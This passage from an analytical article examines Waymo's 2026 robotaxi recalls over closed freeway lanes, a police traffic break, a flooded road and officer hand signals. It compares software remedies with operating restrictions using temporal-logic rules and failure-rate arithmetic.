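| 11 and 19 April | Six cars enter construction zones in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
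| 16–29 June | Waymo installs the remedy and begins its return to freeways |
| 1 October – 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California's freeway ban takes effect |
| 17 November | The ban becomes public, and Waymo confirms a pause in other markets |
| 19 November | Waymo files the second freeway recall |

Waymo listed 13 entries over 38 days in spring and 11 over 40 days in autumn. The autumn entries show that the June update had not removed every cause, but the two counts are not enough to compare failure rates. Waymo has not published how many closures its cars passed correctly in either period, and the cars may have driven many more freeway miles in autumn. The spring report also mentions "other events" without describing them.

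The new incidents also make it somewhat more likely that the cars failed to recognise the closures. If the update had firmly prioritised avoiding closed lanes over avoiding other hazards, a car that recognised a closure should have stayed out of it. But Waymo promised only a "more appropriate" priority, so a car might still drive through the cones to avoid a serious enough hazard. A Reuters story in Claims Journal reports that Waymo attributed the new incidents to unusual circumstances, which is compatible with either explanation.

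The second recall is broader than the June recall. It concerns closed freeway lanes, including those closed for reasons other than construction, and covers 4,488 cars with fifth- or sixth-generation systems. The June recall covered 3,871 cars, all with fifth-generation systems.

### California's ban

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, restricted Waymo's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told KQED for *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working. He noted that this happened after the corrective actions that followed the May incidents.

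The DMV cited an incident in which three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates it to 5 November, which would put the three cars among Waymo's eight. KQED places it in the following week, which would fit the three entries of 9 November. The date matters little for the cause, but the discrepancy shows how hard it is to match a regulator's list to a manufacturer's.

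Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in its markets outside California, beyond the state's authority. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin as the five areas that had freeway service. Waymo continued to offer rides on ordinary streets and to test on freeways with a trained specialist behind the wheel.

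Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". As with the school buses, the lack of collisions is weak evidence of safety. Even if the 11 entries were independent, the collision risk could be as high as about 24% per entry, at the 95% confidence level. The word "isolated" is hard to defend after 24 entries and two recalls. Waymo also cited its overall crash record again, but that record mostly covers roads without workers on them.

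Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) notes that experts had expected freeways to be the easiest roads for automated vehicles. That expectation is reasonable in normal traffic, because everyone on a freeway travels in the same direction and nobody is on foot. The German motorway formulas and UN Regulation 157 both rely on such conditions. They no longer hold in a construction zone, which puts workers and slow machinery on a road where a car at 65 mph covers about 29 metres a second.

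### The traffic break on Interstate 280

The DMV also cited an encounter with the California Highway Patrol on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, which Potter dates to 6 November. Officers were running a traffic break, which Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes as one or more police cars weaving slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back while crews clear debris or a crash ahead. A Waymo car tried to get past and briefly drove onto the shoulder. An officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

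A traffic break has no signs, cones or lane markings, and it moves. The software may have detected only a slow vehicle that kept changing lanes, which would be reasonable to overtake. It could also have recognised a police car with its lights on but had no rule for staying behind when the car was not trying to pass. Hogan, a journalist who was confused by a first traffic break but stayed behind the police car, thinks the software could not interpret a novel situation. That is plausible, but Hogan was judging from a video. Neither Waymo nor the DMV has published what the software had detected, so there is no firm basis for choosing between these explanations.

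The June remedy may not have applied here. Waymo says its improved response to emergency vehicles works when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone, and this car was on an open freeway. Engineers often add such conditions so that a new rule does not affect driving elsewhere, but they also keep the rule from helping in similar situations the engineers did not anticipate.

### A flooded road in San Antonio

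On 20 April, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo completed, the car detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed and kept driving.

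According to this record, the software had detected the water and classed it as potentially impassable, and the car changed its speed as a result. The software therefore did not completely fail to recognise the scene, but the response was wrong because the car should have stopped.

It is less clear why the vehicle did not stop. Waymo limits the defect to "higher speed roadways", so the response may have depended on the type of road. Engineers may have programmed the software to stop for water only on slower streets. Or the software may have been able to stop on faster roads too, but wrongly gave priority to avoiding a stop where the next driver might arrive at 40 mph. Waymo left the form's section on the cause blank, as it had in the school bus recall.

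The word "potentially" also matters, because someone has to set a threshold for how likely it must be that the water is too deep before the car stops. This is much like the risk thresholds in Wongpiromsarn's rulebooks. Most water on a road is shallow, and a car that stopped for every puddle would be useless in the rain and sometimes dangerous. But if the threshold was too high, the car could have had the right response and the right priorities and still driven into the water. Recorded driving helps little in setting the threshold, because a driver who gets through deep water may only have been lucky.

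Waymo restricted all 3,791 affected cars the same day. It used weather-related controls and map changes to stop them from driving at times and in places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall in May.

### An officer out of sight

After a collision, Waymo filed a separate recall for traffic that people direct by hand, on the same day as the second freeway recall. According to Claims Journal, a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, and then something temporarily obstructed the officer. Reuters does not report what the car hit or whether anyone was hurt.

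界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese news report based on NHTSA's recall information, describes a defect that might keep a car from staying stopped after it first stops for an officer's hand signals. The recall covers 4,488 cars with software from before the 17 September 2026 update. Waymo finished updating them on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

The car had therefore recognised the officer and begun the right response, but it did not keep that response going. Temporal logic can express one way this might happen. With U for "until", compare two rules:

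```
Momentary:  G( officer_signals_stop ⇒ stopped )
Lasting:    G( officer_signals_stop ⇒ ( stopped U released ) )
```

Suppose a van passes between the car and the officer two seconds after the officer signals it to stop.

| Time | In the car's view | Momentary rule | Lasting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Officer signalling stop | Stop | Stop |
| 2 s | Van in front of the officer | No requirement | Stay stopped |
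| 4 s | Officer signalling stop | Stop | Stay stopped |
| 7 s | Officer waving the car on | No requirement | Free to go |

Under the momentary rule, the car may move off as soon as the van blocks its view. If it accelerates at 2 m/s², it will have moved four metres by the time the officer reappears, which could put it well into the intersection. Under the lasting rule, the car must stay in place until the officer releases it, even while the van hides the officer.

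This would be a missing response, since the rule does not cover an officer who is out of sight. That explanation fits the description of the defect well, but others also fit. The software may have wrongly concluded that the officer had left, which would be a failure of recognition. Or it may have remembered the signal but given a green light priority over it. In the school bus cases, the cars also stopped correctly and then drove on, which Waymo blamed on a wrong prediction and a wrong priority.

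A rule that a car must stay stopped until an officer waves it on causes a problem if the officer walks away without doing so. The standard "until" in temporal logic requires that the release eventually comes, so the formula would be false however long the car waited. A weaker version lets the car wait forever, which would block the road. Engineers need some other way to end the duty, such as a time limit or a question to a remote assistant. Either can fail, and in Austin a remote assistant gave a wrong answer about a school bus.

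Hogan raises further cases, such as a person who is not a police officer waving a car through a red light. A rule to obey hand signals therefore needs a way to judge who has authority. Human drivers usually judge this from a uniform, a vehicle or the obvious needs of the situation.

### Correcting the response or avoiding the scene

Waymo's update for hand signals changed what a car does when it meets an officer. After the flood, Waymo set limits that made its cars less likely to meet deep water but did not change how they behave when they do. Engineers often call the conditions in which an automated vehicle may drive its operational design domain. Waymo calls them the "approved scope of operation" in its filings.

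The number of failures to expect is:

```
expected failures = number of encounters × share of encounters handled wrongly
```

Suppose a fleet meets 20 flooded roads a year and drives into half of them, for 10 failures. Failures would fall to one a year if new limits kept the cars away from 18 of those roads, or if new software cut the share they drive into from 50% to 5%. But with only the limits, a car that does meet a flood is as likely to drive in as before.

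The two approaches also produce different evidence. If the cars meet plenty of floods in the year after a software correction and enter none of them, the correction probably works. After new limits, a year without an entry may only mean that the cars met no floods. Similarly, Waymo's driverless cars will have no freeway incidents while they stay off the freeways, but that won't be evidence that they can handle a closed lane.

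Restricting operation is still useful, partly because it is fast. Waymo limited driving near floods within a day, but began the June software update 29 days after the Bay Area entries. A freeway ban is also easy to check, because it depends only on which road the car is on. Restrictions also protect people while engineers are unsure of the cause, for example when they don't yet know whether the cars failed to recognise a closure or misjudged its importance.

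The protection depends on how well the scene to be avoided is described. Maps reliably identify freeways, but a "raised risk of flooding" depends on a forecast, and a burst water main can flood a street in dry weather. Conditions can also change after a trip has begun. Hogan asks what a robotaxi would do if police sent it down a detour that led onto a freeway. It would have to disobey the officers or break its own limits, so someone also has to decide which takes priority.

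California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* explains that new state regulations let local emergency officials order a company to keep its cars out of an area during an incident. Cars already inside must leave, and companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Such an order could stop other cars from repeating the first one's mistake, but only if an official knows about the danger and has time to act. The cars already inside still have to drive out safely.

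NHTSA has treated restrictions on Waymo's vehicles as temporary. In its letter on the flood recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the agency acknowledged the new limits as an interim remedy but marked the filing "Remedy Not Supplied" and required an amended report. In its June letter on the freeway recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), it also distinguished the interim restriction from the coming software update.

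At the end of November, Waymo still had no final fix for the second freeway recall and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime, as Hale (2026) reports in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*. The California DMV has set no timetable for lifting its ban. It first wants proof that the driverless system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

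Potter does not report how much proof the DMV would accept. Waymo could gather some by testing with specialists behind the wheel, who can take over before a car enters a closed lane. If the cars passed 300 independent closures without needing a takeover, Waymo could be 95% confident that they fail at fewer than about 1% of closures of the same kind. But a fleet that met 1,000 closures a month could still enter up to about 10 of them.
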